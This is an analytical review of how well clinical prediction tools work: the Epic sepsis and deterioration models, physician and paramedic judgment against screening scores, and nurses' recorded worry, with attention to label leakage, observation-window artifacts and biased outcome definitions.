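| 16:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 16:20 | The model recalculates with the antibiotic order in the record, and the alert goes off | 8 |
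| 17:00 | A blood test shows failing kidneys, and she now meets the sepsis criteria | 8 |
| 20:00 | She moves to intensive care | 20 |

If every score counts, the patient's peak is 20 and the model caught her sepsis. If only the scores before 17:00 count, her peak is 8 and the alert appears to have come 40 minutes early. If only the scores before the first order count, her peak is 4 and the model missed her sepsis. The doctor had suspected sepsis 70 minutes before the alert.

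Jenna Wiens, who led the Michigan study, says in the University of Michigan's account that some of the model's data probably encodes, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". To see which orders mattered most, her team repeated the analysis for one kind of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores before the fluid order and 0.53 for those before the blood culture order. It was 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (lactate or cultures).

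The researchers suggest that cultures matter most because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis. This is plausible, but the analysis cannot show that the model used the culture order itself. If antibiotics were ordered after the culture, discarding every score after the culture order also discards the scores that followed the antibiotic order. The small effect of fluids is easier to explain, because this cut-off removed few scores. Only 29% of patients with sepsis had a fluid order, and the median order came four minutes after they met the criteria.

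The orders are also an imperfect record of what clinicians thought. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Some of those were probably for an ordinary infection or an operation, before anyone suspected sepsis. In addition, 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, which are prepared groups of orders that a doctor can select together. If a doctor orders lactate as part of a routine set, the evaluation counts sepsis as recognized and ignores any later alert, even if the staff did not yet suspect sepsis.

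An alert may still help after a doctor suspects sepsis. For example, it might lead a doctor who is waiting for a lactate result to give antibiotics sooner. But the model's AUROC was 0.55 before the first treatment order, so this benefit is probably small.

The Michigan alert was live for part of the study, which could have made the model's results look better. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures, the score came before the order and counted as a success. Kamran and colleagues expect this made little difference, because the earlier Michigan test had similar results when stays in which an alert could have reached staff were excluded.

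### How much of the fall comes from predicting earlier

Moving the cut-off earlier removes the orders, but also hours of pulse readings, laboratory results and nursing notes. Any model would probably do worse with less data and more time before the outcome. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria.

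To separate these effects, the researchers built a comparison model that used no clinician orders. It was also a penalized logistic regression, but its inputs were vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

| Scores that count | Epic model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |
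| Fall in AUROC | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The comparison model did not use orders, so leakage through orders cannot explain the 0.09 fall in its AUROC. If the Epic model would have lost the same amount for the same reasons, predicting earlier caused about three-fifths of its fall from 0.62 to 0.47, and losing the orders caused the remaining 0.06. This split is rough, because the two models also differ in their other inputs and an AUROC does not divide neatly into parts. It suggests that the usual summary of the study, that the model was copying doctors, explains less than half of the Epic model's fall.

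Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the Epic model outperformed the simpler model by only 0.02, even though it also used medicines, laboratory results and procedures. Without the scores that followed an order, it performed worse than that model.

The researchers also divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the Epic model did worse on scores from before treatment than on scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the difference. The gap was smaller in groups with more orders. Those patients had probably been in hospital longer, so the gap may have been smaller partly because the model had scored them over a longer period.

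### Unequal observation windows

A model with no predictive ability can have an AUROC below 0.5 if the AUROC uses each patient's highest score and the model scores patients without sepsis for longer than those who develop it. The sepsis model's AUROC of 0.47 therefore doesn't establish that it gave lower scores to patients who were about to develop sepsis, even though the 95% confidence interval (0.46 to 0.48) rules out ordinary chance as the reason it fell below 0.5.

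Suppose each score is a random number, unrelated to the patient or to the score before it. One patient has sepsis and n scores, and another has no sepsis and m scores. The highest of all n + m numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it belongs to the patient with sepsis is:

AUROC = n / (n + m)

In the Michigan study, the model produced a score every 20 minutes. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria 5 hours after admission and had about 15 scores by then. The median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours and had about 258 scores. If the scores were random, the AUROC for this pair would be 15/273, or 0.05.

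If every score up to discharge counts, the imbalance reverses. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, long enough for about 804 scores, and random numbers would give an AUROC of 0.76.

Real scores change slowly, so the true effect is much smaller than in this example. If each patient's score never changed, the number of scores would make no difference. Still, unequal windows probably raised the 0.87 and lowered the 0.62 and 0.47, so the gap between the first figure and the other two overstates the effect of leakage.

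Researchers can correct for this by onset matching, as Do and colleagues did in Berlin. They randomly paired each patient without sepsis with a patient who developed it, requiring the first patient's stay to be at least as long as the second patient's time to onset. They then ignored everything after that hour in both records. This raised their highest-score AUROC, and it would probably raise Michigan's 0.47 too. The Berlin study used a different model on intensive care patients, so it cannot show by how much.

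Kamran and colleagues may also have cut off scores at the first order only for patients with sepsis, and used scores from the whole stay for everyone else. They report order times only for patients with sepsis, and the share of other patients flagged hardly changed between cut-offs. If so, the comparison included a high score that followed an antibiotic order for a pneumonia patient who never developed sepsis, but excluded such a score for a patient with sepsis. A fairer comparison would cut off scores at the first order for both groups.

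The 20% sensitivity does not have this problem, because it depends only on patients with sepsis. It is also close to the North Carolina result, in which about one in five patients with sepsis had reached a score of 8 shortly before a clinician's first order. The claim that four out of five patients with sepsis had not triggered the alert before clinicians acted is therefore more reliable than the claim that the model ranked patients no better than chance.

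The model may have had some ability to identify sepsis early. It flagged a fifth of the patients with sepsis in the few hours before an order, but it flagged a similar share of the other patients over entire stays, which typically lasted 86 hours. This comparison would be weaker evidence of early detection if most alerts came soon after admission, as they did for version 2 in the four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues.

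Kamran and colleagues studied only one medical centre. Wong, Currey and colleagues later ran a similar test on version 1 in their four health systems, including Michigan, and concluded that it did not maintain moderate performance against clinician recognition. They also applied the test to version 2, as did Dutta and colleagues, and that version mostly performed better.

### Predictions from clinicians' actions alone

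In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) had already asked how well a model could perform with almost no data except a record of what clinicians did. They call data "clinician-initiated" if it exists because a clinician made a decision, such as ordering an unusual test. The test result is not clinician-initiated, because it reflects the patient's physical condition.

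Even the timing of a test can help predict a patient's outcome. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier research on white-cell counts, in which patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours were on average less likely to be alive three years later than patients with abnormal counts. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, and that worry can predict survival better than the test result.

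The researchers used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records listed the tests, medicines and procedures each patient received on the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. They added demographics and basic admission details, such as whether the patient had come through the emergency department. They compared their models with published ones that used full electronic records from 216,221 patients.

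| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges models were at a disadvantage because their data ended at midnight. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of care, while the published models had a full 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should exceed the charges models' accuracy before anyone claims it can guide a doctor's decisions about individual patients.

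This is a sensible minimum standard, but the results do not show how the full-record models worked. Two sources of data can predict the same deaths because both reflect how ill the patient is. A ventilator charge and a low oxygen reading often reflect the same failing lungs, and a model could use the reading without the charge. The patients also came from different hospitals, which affects an AUROC. The gap for deaths is not especially small either. The charges model ranked 11% of pairs in the wrong order and the full-record model 5%, so the fuller data was associated with fewer than half as many errors.

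A second experiment gives some evidence that the meaning of an order depends on the diagnosis. The researchers trained one model only on patients with heart attacks and another on all patients, then tested both on heart attack admissions from 2018. The specialized model did better, although it had far less training data. They think this is because standard care follows once a doctor has diagnosed a heart attack, so departures from that care become informative. In a mixed group of patients, doctors can place the same order for many reasons.

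Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how a model that relies on orders could mislead a doctor. Suppose she orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. She rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because of the order. If she then orders more tests to find out why, her behaviour no longer matches the records used to train the model, which creates dataset shift.

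A model that uses clinicians' actions as inputs can still help a hospital plan the next day's staffing. The hospital needs to know how ill its patients are, even if their doctors already know. Those inputs become a problem when the hospital uses the same prediction to warn those doctors, because it may tell them only what they already know.

### Order-related inputs in newer models

Removing antibiotic orders from a model does not remove every trace of clinicians' suspicion, because many models also record whether a measurement is missing. A missing lactate result, for example, often means that nobody was worried enough to order the test. Do and colleagues included such indicators in their intensive care model because they can capture useful information about testing, but warn that the indicators may also encode the habits of a particular hospital.

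A 2026 paper, *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, examined how much each input contributed to the alerts of a model that predicts events in intensive care up to 12 hours ahead. In 42% of the periods with alerts, the largest contribution came from information about the record, chiefly the time since admission to intensive care. In another 23%, it came from an indicator of missing data, usually the absence of a lactate result.

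All of these inputs were available before the event, so the model did not use information from the future. But according to the paper, that does not make them independent of clinicians' judgment. If the team suspects deterioration and sends a lactate sample at 9:00, then starts a drug to raise blood pressure at 11:00, a prediction made at 9:05 already uses a record of their suspicion.

Researchers could check for this problem by refitting the model without the inputs that depend on clinicians' decisions, or by repeating the Michigan test with matched observation windows. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal it, because clinicians there order lactate tests for the same reasons.

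## Emergency physicians compared directly with sepsis screening tools

Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, asked emergency physicians in Minneapolis to estimate how likely sepsis was in 2,484 critically ill patients. Within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival, the physicians ranked sepsis risk more accurately than four common screening tools and a regression model the researchers had built. But a patient counted as septic only if the hospital's own doctors had made that diagnosis by discharge, which favours the physicians. When Swedish researchers tested ambulance crews against a different outcome, a simple score did better than them.

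### Estimates at 15 and 60 minutes

The hospital, Hennepin Healthcare, sends its sickest emergency patients straight to a four-bed resuscitation area. Between September 2020 and May 2022, research staff enrolled adults who arrived there with no obvious cause for their illness. They excluded patients with injuries, strokes, heart attacks or cardiac arrest, women in labour, and transfers from other hospitals. An observer showed the treating doctor the question "What is the likelihood that this patient has sepsis?" on a tablet, and the doctor marked a point on a scale from 0 to 100. The observer asked again about an hour after arrival. The outcome was a discharge diagnosis code for sepsis, which 275 patients (11%) received.

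The regression model was a LASSO, a penalized logistic regression like version 1 of Epic's model. The last column of the table gives the share of patients whose records held enough data to calculate each tool's score. It comes from *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, a critique by an emergency physician, Morgenstern (2024).

| Method | What it uses | AUROC at 15 minutes (95% confidence interval) | Complete data at 15 minutes |
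|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's estimate | Whatever the doctor has seen and heard | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | – |
| LASSO model | Recorded clinical data, with weights fitted to this hospital's patients | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.87) | – |
| qSOFA | One point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness | 0.67 (0.64 to 0.71) | 100% |
| SIRS | One point each for abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white-cell count | 0.67 (0.64 to 0.70) | 7% |
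| SOFA | 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, mostly from blood tests | 0.67 (0.63 to 0.70) | 2% |
| MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) | Points for abnormal pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and alertness | 0.66 (0.64 to 0.69) | 59% |

The physicians' median estimate was 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for those without it. Taming the SRU's *Sniffing out Sepsis*, a review from the University of Cincinnati's emergency department, reports the physicians' results at a cutoff of 50. Sensitivity was 82.5% and specificity 84.9% at 15 minutes, and both were two or three percentage points higher at 60 minutes. The extra data available by then did not meaningfully change the comparison.

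The four standard tools did badly partly because the researchers tested them in a resuscitation area, where almost everyone has abnormal vital signs. Among the patients without sepsis whom doctors correctly rated as unlikely to have it, the median pulse was 100, and SIRS gives a point for any pulse above 90. Missing data must also have made SOFA less accurate, since hardly any patient had all the necessary blood results at 15 minutes. Morgenstern adds that SIRS and SOFA alone cannot diagnose sepsis, because the diagnosis also requires a clinician to suspect infection. The result is still a good reason not to use these tools alone as a screen on arrival. Current guidelines already caution against relying only on qSOFA, according to *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (2026).

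Using only recorded data, the LASSO model closed about three-quarters of the gap between the standard tools and the doctors, who still led it by 0.06. Most of the doctors' lead over SIRS or qSOFA therefore probably doesn't depend on things that only a person at the bedside can notice.

The comparison also favored the model because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the same hospital's data and tested it on the other 20%. Its published confidence interval looks too narrow for that test set, which would contain only about 55 patients with sepsis. A rough calculation gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.91 for a group of that size. If the 0.84 includes patients whose records were used to train the model, it overstates the model's performance, and the doctors' true lead was larger.

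No commercial model took part, so the study cannot show how these doctors would have compared with the Epic Sepsis Model.

### What a doctor at the bedside can know

Two 70-year-old men might arrive within an hour of each other, both drowsy, with a pulse of 120, a blood pressure of 88 and fast breathing. Every tool in the table would give them the same score. The ambulance crew found the first man beside a basin of black vomit, and his wife says he takes ibuprofen for his back. The second has a urinary catheter that stopped draining yesterday, and he has been shivering all night. A doctor would probably suspect a bleeding ulcer in the first man and sepsis in the second, and might rate their likelihood of sepsis at 10 and 90 respectively.

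The doctor in this example can use the patient's history, his appearance and the crew's account. SIRS adds a point for a fast pulse whatever the cause, but a doctor can consider another diagnosis, such as bleeding, and lower her estimate of sepsis if it explains the pulse. Morgenstern mentions that doctors in this department also had early ultrasound.

This explanation for the doctors' success is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They collected one number from each doctor and did not record the reasons for it. Laboratory results probably contributed little to the doctors' lead at 15 minutes, although Morgenstern assumes the doctors had them by then. Figures in the same team's follow-up paper, *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis* (Pandey, Knack and colleagues, 2025), indicate that only about a fifth of the patients with sepsis had a lactate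 result by that time and none had a urine result.

### An outcome that doctors helped to decide

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys. She writes "sepsis" in her notes, the ward team keeps her diagnosis, and a coder enters a code for sepsis at discharge. Her colleague sees a similar patient but records pneumonia instead. His patient gets the same antibiotics and leaves with codes for pneumonia and kidney injury. By the study's rules, both doctors were right, but a tool that gave both patients a high score would have been wrong about the second.

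This problem could affect many patients. Two of the Minneapolis researchers had earlier co-written a study which found that most emergency department patients who met sepsis criteria were not diagnosed with sepsis at discharge (Litell, Guirgis and colleagues, 2021). Some of those patients will have met the criteria without having sepsis. Relias Media's *Certain Patients Might Meet Criteria, Still Do Not Receive Formal Sepsis Diagnosis* gives the example of a confused patient with a chronic heart rhythm disorder. His pulse is always fast and his blood-thinning medicine alters a clotting test, so he meets the criteria for reasons unrelated to infection.

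Other patients probably had sepsis that nobody diagnosed. In *A Sepsis-related Diagnosis Impacts Interventions and Predicts Outcomes for Emergency Patients*, only 121 of 364 emergency patients with severe sepsis (33%) received a sepsis-related diagnosis from the treating emergency physician. On average, those 121 had a faster pulse, a higher temperature and lower blood pressure than the rest. A study that identifies sepsis by doctors' diagnoses may therefore leave out the least typical cases, which would be the hardest for doctors to recognize.

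Morgenstern argues that the errors in the label go the other way and that the doctors did better than their figures suggest. He looked at ten patients whom doctors had rated as unlikely to have sepsis but who later received the diagnosis, and he thinks most of them may have developed it after leaving the emergency department. SGEM's *More than a Feeling* (2024), the page for a podcast on which he was the guest, describes one of them, a patient with a blocked blood supply to the intestine who met no SIRS criteria. The study counted only sepsis codes flagged as present on arrival, which should have excluded late cases, but whoever sets that flag has to judge from the chart.

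Both kinds of error are possible, but they could change the result by different amounts. At 15 minutes, the doctors gave a low estimate to 48 patients who later received a sepsis code. If all those codes were wrong, the doctors' sensitivity would rise from 83% to 100%. They also gave a low estimate to 1,876 patients who never received a code. The number of those patients who had unrecognized sepsis is unknown, but if it was 100, sensitivity would fall to 61%.

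Pandey and colleagues repeated their analysis with another outcome that combined codes for infection and organ failure, so a patient could meet it even if no doctor had written "sepsis". The doctors' accuracy fell only modestly, which is somewhat reassuring, but the codes still came from the treating doctors' diagnoses. The LASSO model may share some of the doctors' advantage because it was trained on the same discharge codes.

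Asking physicians about sepsis may also have affected the diagnoses they recorded. The 59 physicians were asked twice per patient, for an average of about 42 patients each. Morgenstern suggests that the question could have prompted some of them to consider sepsis when they otherwise would not have. Those physicians might then have written it in the chart.

### Patients whom the doctors misjudged

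Pandey and colleagues treated an estimate of 50 or more at 15 minutes as a diagnosis of sepsis:

| Doctor's estimate at 15 minutes | Sepsis code at discharge | No sepsis code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 227 | 333 |
| Below 50 | 48 | 1,876 |

The doctors wrongly suspected sepsis about seven times as often as they missed it. (The follow-up gives the number of wrong suspicions as both 333 and 213, but only 333 fits its specificity of 85%.) Of the patients they thought more likely than not to have sepsis, 41% received the diagnosis. The doctors ranked patients well, but their estimates were too high to use as probabilities.

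Doctors most often wrongly suspected sepsis in older patients and in those with low blood pressure, low oxygen, poor kidney function, or an abnormal temperature or white-cell count. This may be sensible caution, since such patients are likely to do badly if they have untreated sepsis. Lowering the cutoff for the doctors' estimates to 10 would make them more useful for ruling sepsis out, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 52%.

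The patients doctors missed at 15 minutes looked less ill than those they identified, with a median systolic blood pressure of 130, compared with 115, and a normal median temperature. Their blood tests, once available, were at least as abnormal, with a slightly higher median lactate and white-cell count. By 60 minutes, the doctors had raised their estimates to 50 or more for 25 of these 48 patients. Pandey and colleagues call this a "rescue diagnosis" and suggest that earlier blood tests, with alerts about abnormal results, could reduce missed cases.

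Estimates for the other 23 patients stayed below 50, and the follow-up describes these patients as persistently missed. A sensitivity of 85.1% at 60 minutes implies that 41 of the 275 patients had estimates below 50 at that point, so in about 18 cases doctors had apparently suspected sepsis correctly and then lowered their estimates below 50.

Doctors evidently treated many patients whose chance of sepsis they put below 50%. Of the 48 patients, 42 received antibiotics within three hours. The median time to antibiotics was 48 minutes for them and 38 minutes for patients whom doctors had identified at once. Morgenstern would have preferred to ask the doctors whether they intended to treat for sepsis, because a screening tool would have to improve that decision.

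Two of the 23 persistently missed patients died in hospital (9%), compared with 18% of those whom doctors identified at once. The missed patients were probably less ill to begin with, and after adjusting for age, organ function and lactate, the researchers found no link between an early miss and death. There were so few deaths that the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate harm. A much larger study in the 2026 review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* had a similar pattern before any adjustment. Of 3,794 patients with unrecognized sepsis, 2.3% died in hospital, compared with 10.4% of 7,714 with recognized sepsis.

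### Ambulance crews against early warning scores

Doctors in a resuscitation area see patients who have already been identified as dangerously ill. Sepsis is harder to recognize in people who look less sick on arrival, according to both Taming the SRU and Morgenstern. Some of these patients get worse later on a ward, where the first sign may be a nurse's worry. Ambulance crews see a wider range of illness and have fewer tests and less diagnostic training than physicians.

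Wallgren, Sjölin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of NEWS2, RETTS, clinical judgment and the Predict Sepsis screening tools*, studied 323 adults taken by ambulance to hospitals in Stockholm in 2017 and 2018. The ambulance crews, each with at least one specialist nurse, suspected that all of them had an infection. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they met the Sepsis-3 definition within 36 hours of arrival, and 144 (45%) did.

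The researchers mainly compared clinical judgment with NEWS2, an early warning score that adds up points for six vital signs, and RETTS, a Swedish triage system that assigns colours by urgency. They also tested three short checklists of their own, called the Predict Sepsis tools. They counted clinical judgment as positive if the crew had recorded sepsis as the patient's main condition.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC at this cut-off |
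|---|---|---|---|
| Crew recorded sepsis | 40% | 74% | 0.57 |
| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 74% | 61% | 0.67 |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 58% | 78% | 0.68 |
| RETTS orange or red | 83% | 45% | 0.64 |
| RETTS red | 23% | 92% | 0.57 |
| Predict Sepsis tools, 2 or more | 87% to 91% | 39% to 49% | 0.65 to 0.68 |

At a threshold of 7, NEWS2 identified more of the patients with sepsis than the crews did and raised fewer false alarms. The crews' AUROC was no better than that of RETTS red and worse than that of every other tool. The Predict Sepsis figures are less reliable, because Wallgren and colleagues tested those tools on the same patients they had used to develop them.

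However, the crews had to choose one main condition, so a nurse who suspected sepsis from pneumonia but recorded a breathing problem would count as having missed the sepsis. The Minneapolis doctors, by contrast, could express partial suspicion on a 100-point scale. The crews had also already judged which patients had an infection, and NEWS2 benefited from that selection. The crews identified 13 of 17 patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, roughly the same share as NEWS2 at a threshold of 7.

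The Stockholm and Minneapolis results probably differ partly because the studies used different outcomes. The Stockholm outcome, Sepsis-3, requires a rise in SOFA, which partly reflects blood pressure, alertness and oxygen levels. NEWS2 gives points for all of these, so the scores had an advantage in Stockholm that they lacked in Minneapolis, where the outcome favoured the doctors. The two outcomes also identify very different patients. Of the Stockholm patients who met Sepsis-3 and had a recorded discharge code, only 17% had a code for sepsis.

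A larger English study, *Prehospital early warning scores for adults with suspected sepsis* (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2023), linked ambulance and hospital records for 12,870 patients in Sheffield. Two independent experts reviewed the notes of 655 patients with a hospital code for sepsis and agreed that 368 of them (56%) met the Sepsis-3 definition. The 348 of these who had received urgent treatment counted as the patients that paramedics should have identified. This group still left out most patients whose sepsis no hospital doctor had recognized, because the experts reviewed only coded cases.

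Paramedics' recorded impression of sepsis had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 28%. Goodacre and colleagues then combined the paramedics' judgment with a score, flagging patients who had a NEWS2 above 6 and whom the paramedic suspected of having sepsis or another infection. Sensitivity rose to 45%, while PPV hardly changed, at 27%. The score therefore added information to the paramedics' suspicion of infection. The paramedics already had some help, however, because their electronic record displayed NEWS2.

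Paramedics appear more accurate when the outcome is a doctor's opinion. *Paramedic Recognition of Sepsis in the Prehospital Setting* used the emergency physician's diagnosis as the outcome and found that paramedics had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 79% in 629 patients. The studies also differed in their patients and in how they recorded judgment, so the choice of outcome may not explain all of the gap. But a physician who hears "possible sepsis" from the paramedics at handover is more likely to diagnose it, which would raise their apparent accuracy.

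### Reviews of decision aids in other conditions

Researchers seldom compare decision aids with unaided doctors. David Schriger and two colleagues checked every research article in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015 and found 171 that evaluated an aid, anything from a single blood test to a formal scoring rule. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) reproduces their results. Of the 131 prospective studies, 15 (11%) compared the aid with physicians' judgment, and they found six more comparisons in other publications. The aid outperformed physicians in two of these 21 comparisons. One of the two superior aids was a neural network for patients with chest pain, according to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation*.

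SGEM reports that physicians did better in 29% of the comparisons and that 46% were equal or mixed, so doctors did not win all of the other 19. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between rules and clinical judgment across 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the two missed a similar share of diagnoses. Rules missed fewer in only two comparisons, and in both they wrongly classified more people as having the disease. A rule that only equals an experienced doctor could still help a less experienced one, but these figures don't show whether it does.

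The other 40 studies in Schriger's survey used existing databases, which don't include what a doctor would have estimated. Wong, Currey and colleagues' 2026 test of the revised Epic model also lacked doctors' estimates. It compared the model's scores with the times of clinicians' orders.

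## Ward deterioration scores and the judgment of nurses and doctors

A patient on an ordinary ward may suddenly get worse for many reasons, including sepsis, bleeding, a clot in the lung and a failing heart. Hospitals use deterioration scores to warn staff of such declines, and Epic supplies one, the Epic Deterioration Index, with its record system. In independent tests, the index's average accuracy was close to Epic's own figure. In the largest test, however, a free score that nurses can add up by hand was slightly more accurate.

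Nurses also predict deterioration well, though researchers have rarely compared their judgment with a score on the same patients. A program called CONCERN infers nurses' worry from how they chart, and in a randomized trial fewer patients died on wards that displayed its results.

### What deterioration scores predict and how they differ

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, used a common definition of deterioration: the patient dies on the ward, or moves directly from it to intensive care, within 24 hours of a score. Hospitals record the time of both events, so this outcome is less open to dispute than sepsis. But the decision to transfer a patient depends on whether a bed is free and how worried the staff are, so the outcome partly reflects clinicians' judgment.

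MEWS and NEWS are simple public scores based on vital signs. Unlike MEWS, NEWS also adds points for patients who need extra oxygen. NEWS2, a revision of NEWS, adds a second oxygen scale for patients who retain carbon dioxide.

eCART is a commercial tree-based model with dozens more inputs. Many of them describe trends, such as the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues think trends reduce false alarms from conditions that are abnormal but stable. If a patient's pulse is always fast, MEWS gives points for it each time, while a model with yesterday's readings can treat it as normal for that patient.

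The Epic Deterioration Index and an older competitor, the Rothman Index, are both proprietary. When Edelson and colleagues published their comparison in October 2024, Epic's index was the most widely available of these scores, but there was no peer-reviewed account of its development. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only eCART and the Rothman Index.

### Epic's accuracy claim for the index

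The meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues also covered the deterioration index. Across 15 groups of patients from seven studies, the pooled AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.80). The results from three sites in Epic's documentation average 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) when combined by the same method. On average, the index performed about as well as Epic reported, unlike the first sepsis model.

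As with the sepsis model, the index's AUROC varied widely, from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest figure comes from only 500 patients, all with COVID-19, but the AUROC also differed greatly in general admissions, from 0.72 in a San Diego study to 0.83 at the University of Michigan.

The average depends heavily on the hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, which supplied seven of the 15 groups and two-thirds of the 542,983 encounters. Edelson and colleagues also picked one random score from each stay, whereas three of the other studies used every score, which they say produced lower AUROCs.

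### Six scores on the same patients at Yale

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores at the same moments in 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. The patient deteriorated in 16,693 of those stays (4.6%). For each score, the researchers chose a threshold that gave about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5, the usual trigger for moderate risk. The table's two middle columns cover whole stays, and the last column covers individual scores.

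| Score and threshold | AUROC (range across hospitals) | Stays flagged | Deteriorating patients flagged | Flagged scores followed by deterioration within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 0.895 (0.866 to 0.931) | 20.3% | 83.8% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2, 6 | 0.831 (0.780 to 0.874) | 29.5% | 82.2% | 8.7% |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 (0.784 to 0.870) | 31.8% | 84.2% | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 0.828 (0.746 to 0.881) | 21.0% | 70.7% | 6.9% |
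| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 (0.727 to 0.856) | 33.5% | 82.0% | 6.3% |
| MEWS, 3 | 0.757 (0.720 to 0.806) | 36.3% | 82.6% | 8.2% |

NEWS, a free bedside score, had a higher AUROC than Epic's index at all seven hospitals. At these thresholds, it also flagged 6,170 fewer patients while identifying 370 more of those who deteriorated. The difference is small in practice, since 12% of the patients NEWS flagged later deteriorated, compared with 11% for Epic's index. For eCART the share was 19%, so a more complex model can improve usefully on NEWS.

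The study also compared the scores at a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS of 7, where the median warning was 1 hour for Epic's index, 8 hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART. Epic's median was low mainly because the researchers counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, and its index missed 46% of them. Among patients the index did flag, the median was a little under 39 hours, judging by the published quartiles. The index's main problem at that threshold was that it missed patients, partly because it flagged fewer stays than NEWS did (10.5% compared with 14.2%).

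The study's listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile. The test was external, though, because the developers built the model on data from seven hospitals in Illinois, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's index appeared to outperform NEWS in studies elsewhere, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. Edelson and colleagues suggest that this may have favoured Epic's index, because staff could see its score when deciding whether to call.

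A similar problem could have affected the Yale results. Staff there could see the Epic and Rothman scores, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. The Epic score would have looked more accurate if a high score led a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, and less accurate if it led to treatment that prevented a transfer. Four of the seven hospitals sent alerts to rapid response nurses' phones, but NEWS was ahead both there and at the other three, which suggests that alerts do not explain its lead.

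An index with only moderate accuracy may still help patients. Edelson and colleagues cite a small Stanford University study of an alert that went off when Epic's index reached 65. Patients who crossed that threshold appeared less likely to need a rapid response call, intensive care or resuscitation than those who did not. At Yale, the same threshold would have caught only 30% of deteriorations.

These results don't show how the scores compare with the judgment of nurses and doctors. Edelson and colleagues did not collect clinicians' estimates, and they note that nobody knows whether the scores found deterioration that staff had missed.

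### Nurses' recorded worry

Many hospitals let nurses call for help because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. Worry is the most common reason nurses give for calling a rapid response team, according to *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019). Deterioration scores do not always include this worry, because most record systems have no field for it.

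A 2015 review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, grouped 37 signs and symptoms that worried nurses under ten headings. Nurses often described worrying before the vital signs changed. But the evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows her patient later collapsed may remember more worry than she felt.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues avoided this problem by having nurses record their worry as they worked. On two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic, with 100 beds in total, nurses rated every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and again whenever their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was already deteriorating. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). Patients were transferred to intensive care in 76 of their stays on the units.

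For transfers within 24 hours, the nurses' ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 when the researchers used all five levels and 0.92 when they grouped the ratings into three. Ratings of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, meaning that they were 17.8 times as common before a transfer as at other times. For a rating of 4, the ratio was 40.4. A likelihood ratio converts the risk before a rating into the risk after it:

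odds after the rating = odds before the rating × likelihood ratio

The researchers put the baseline risk of transfer to intensive care at 0.15% per patient-day, rising to 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a 4. That baseline looks too low, because with three shifts a day, 76 transfers in 31,159 patient-shifts come to about 0.7% per patient-day. Applying the same ratios to that baseline gives risks of about 12% and 23%. By either estimate, most patients with the highest rating did not go to intensive care the next day.

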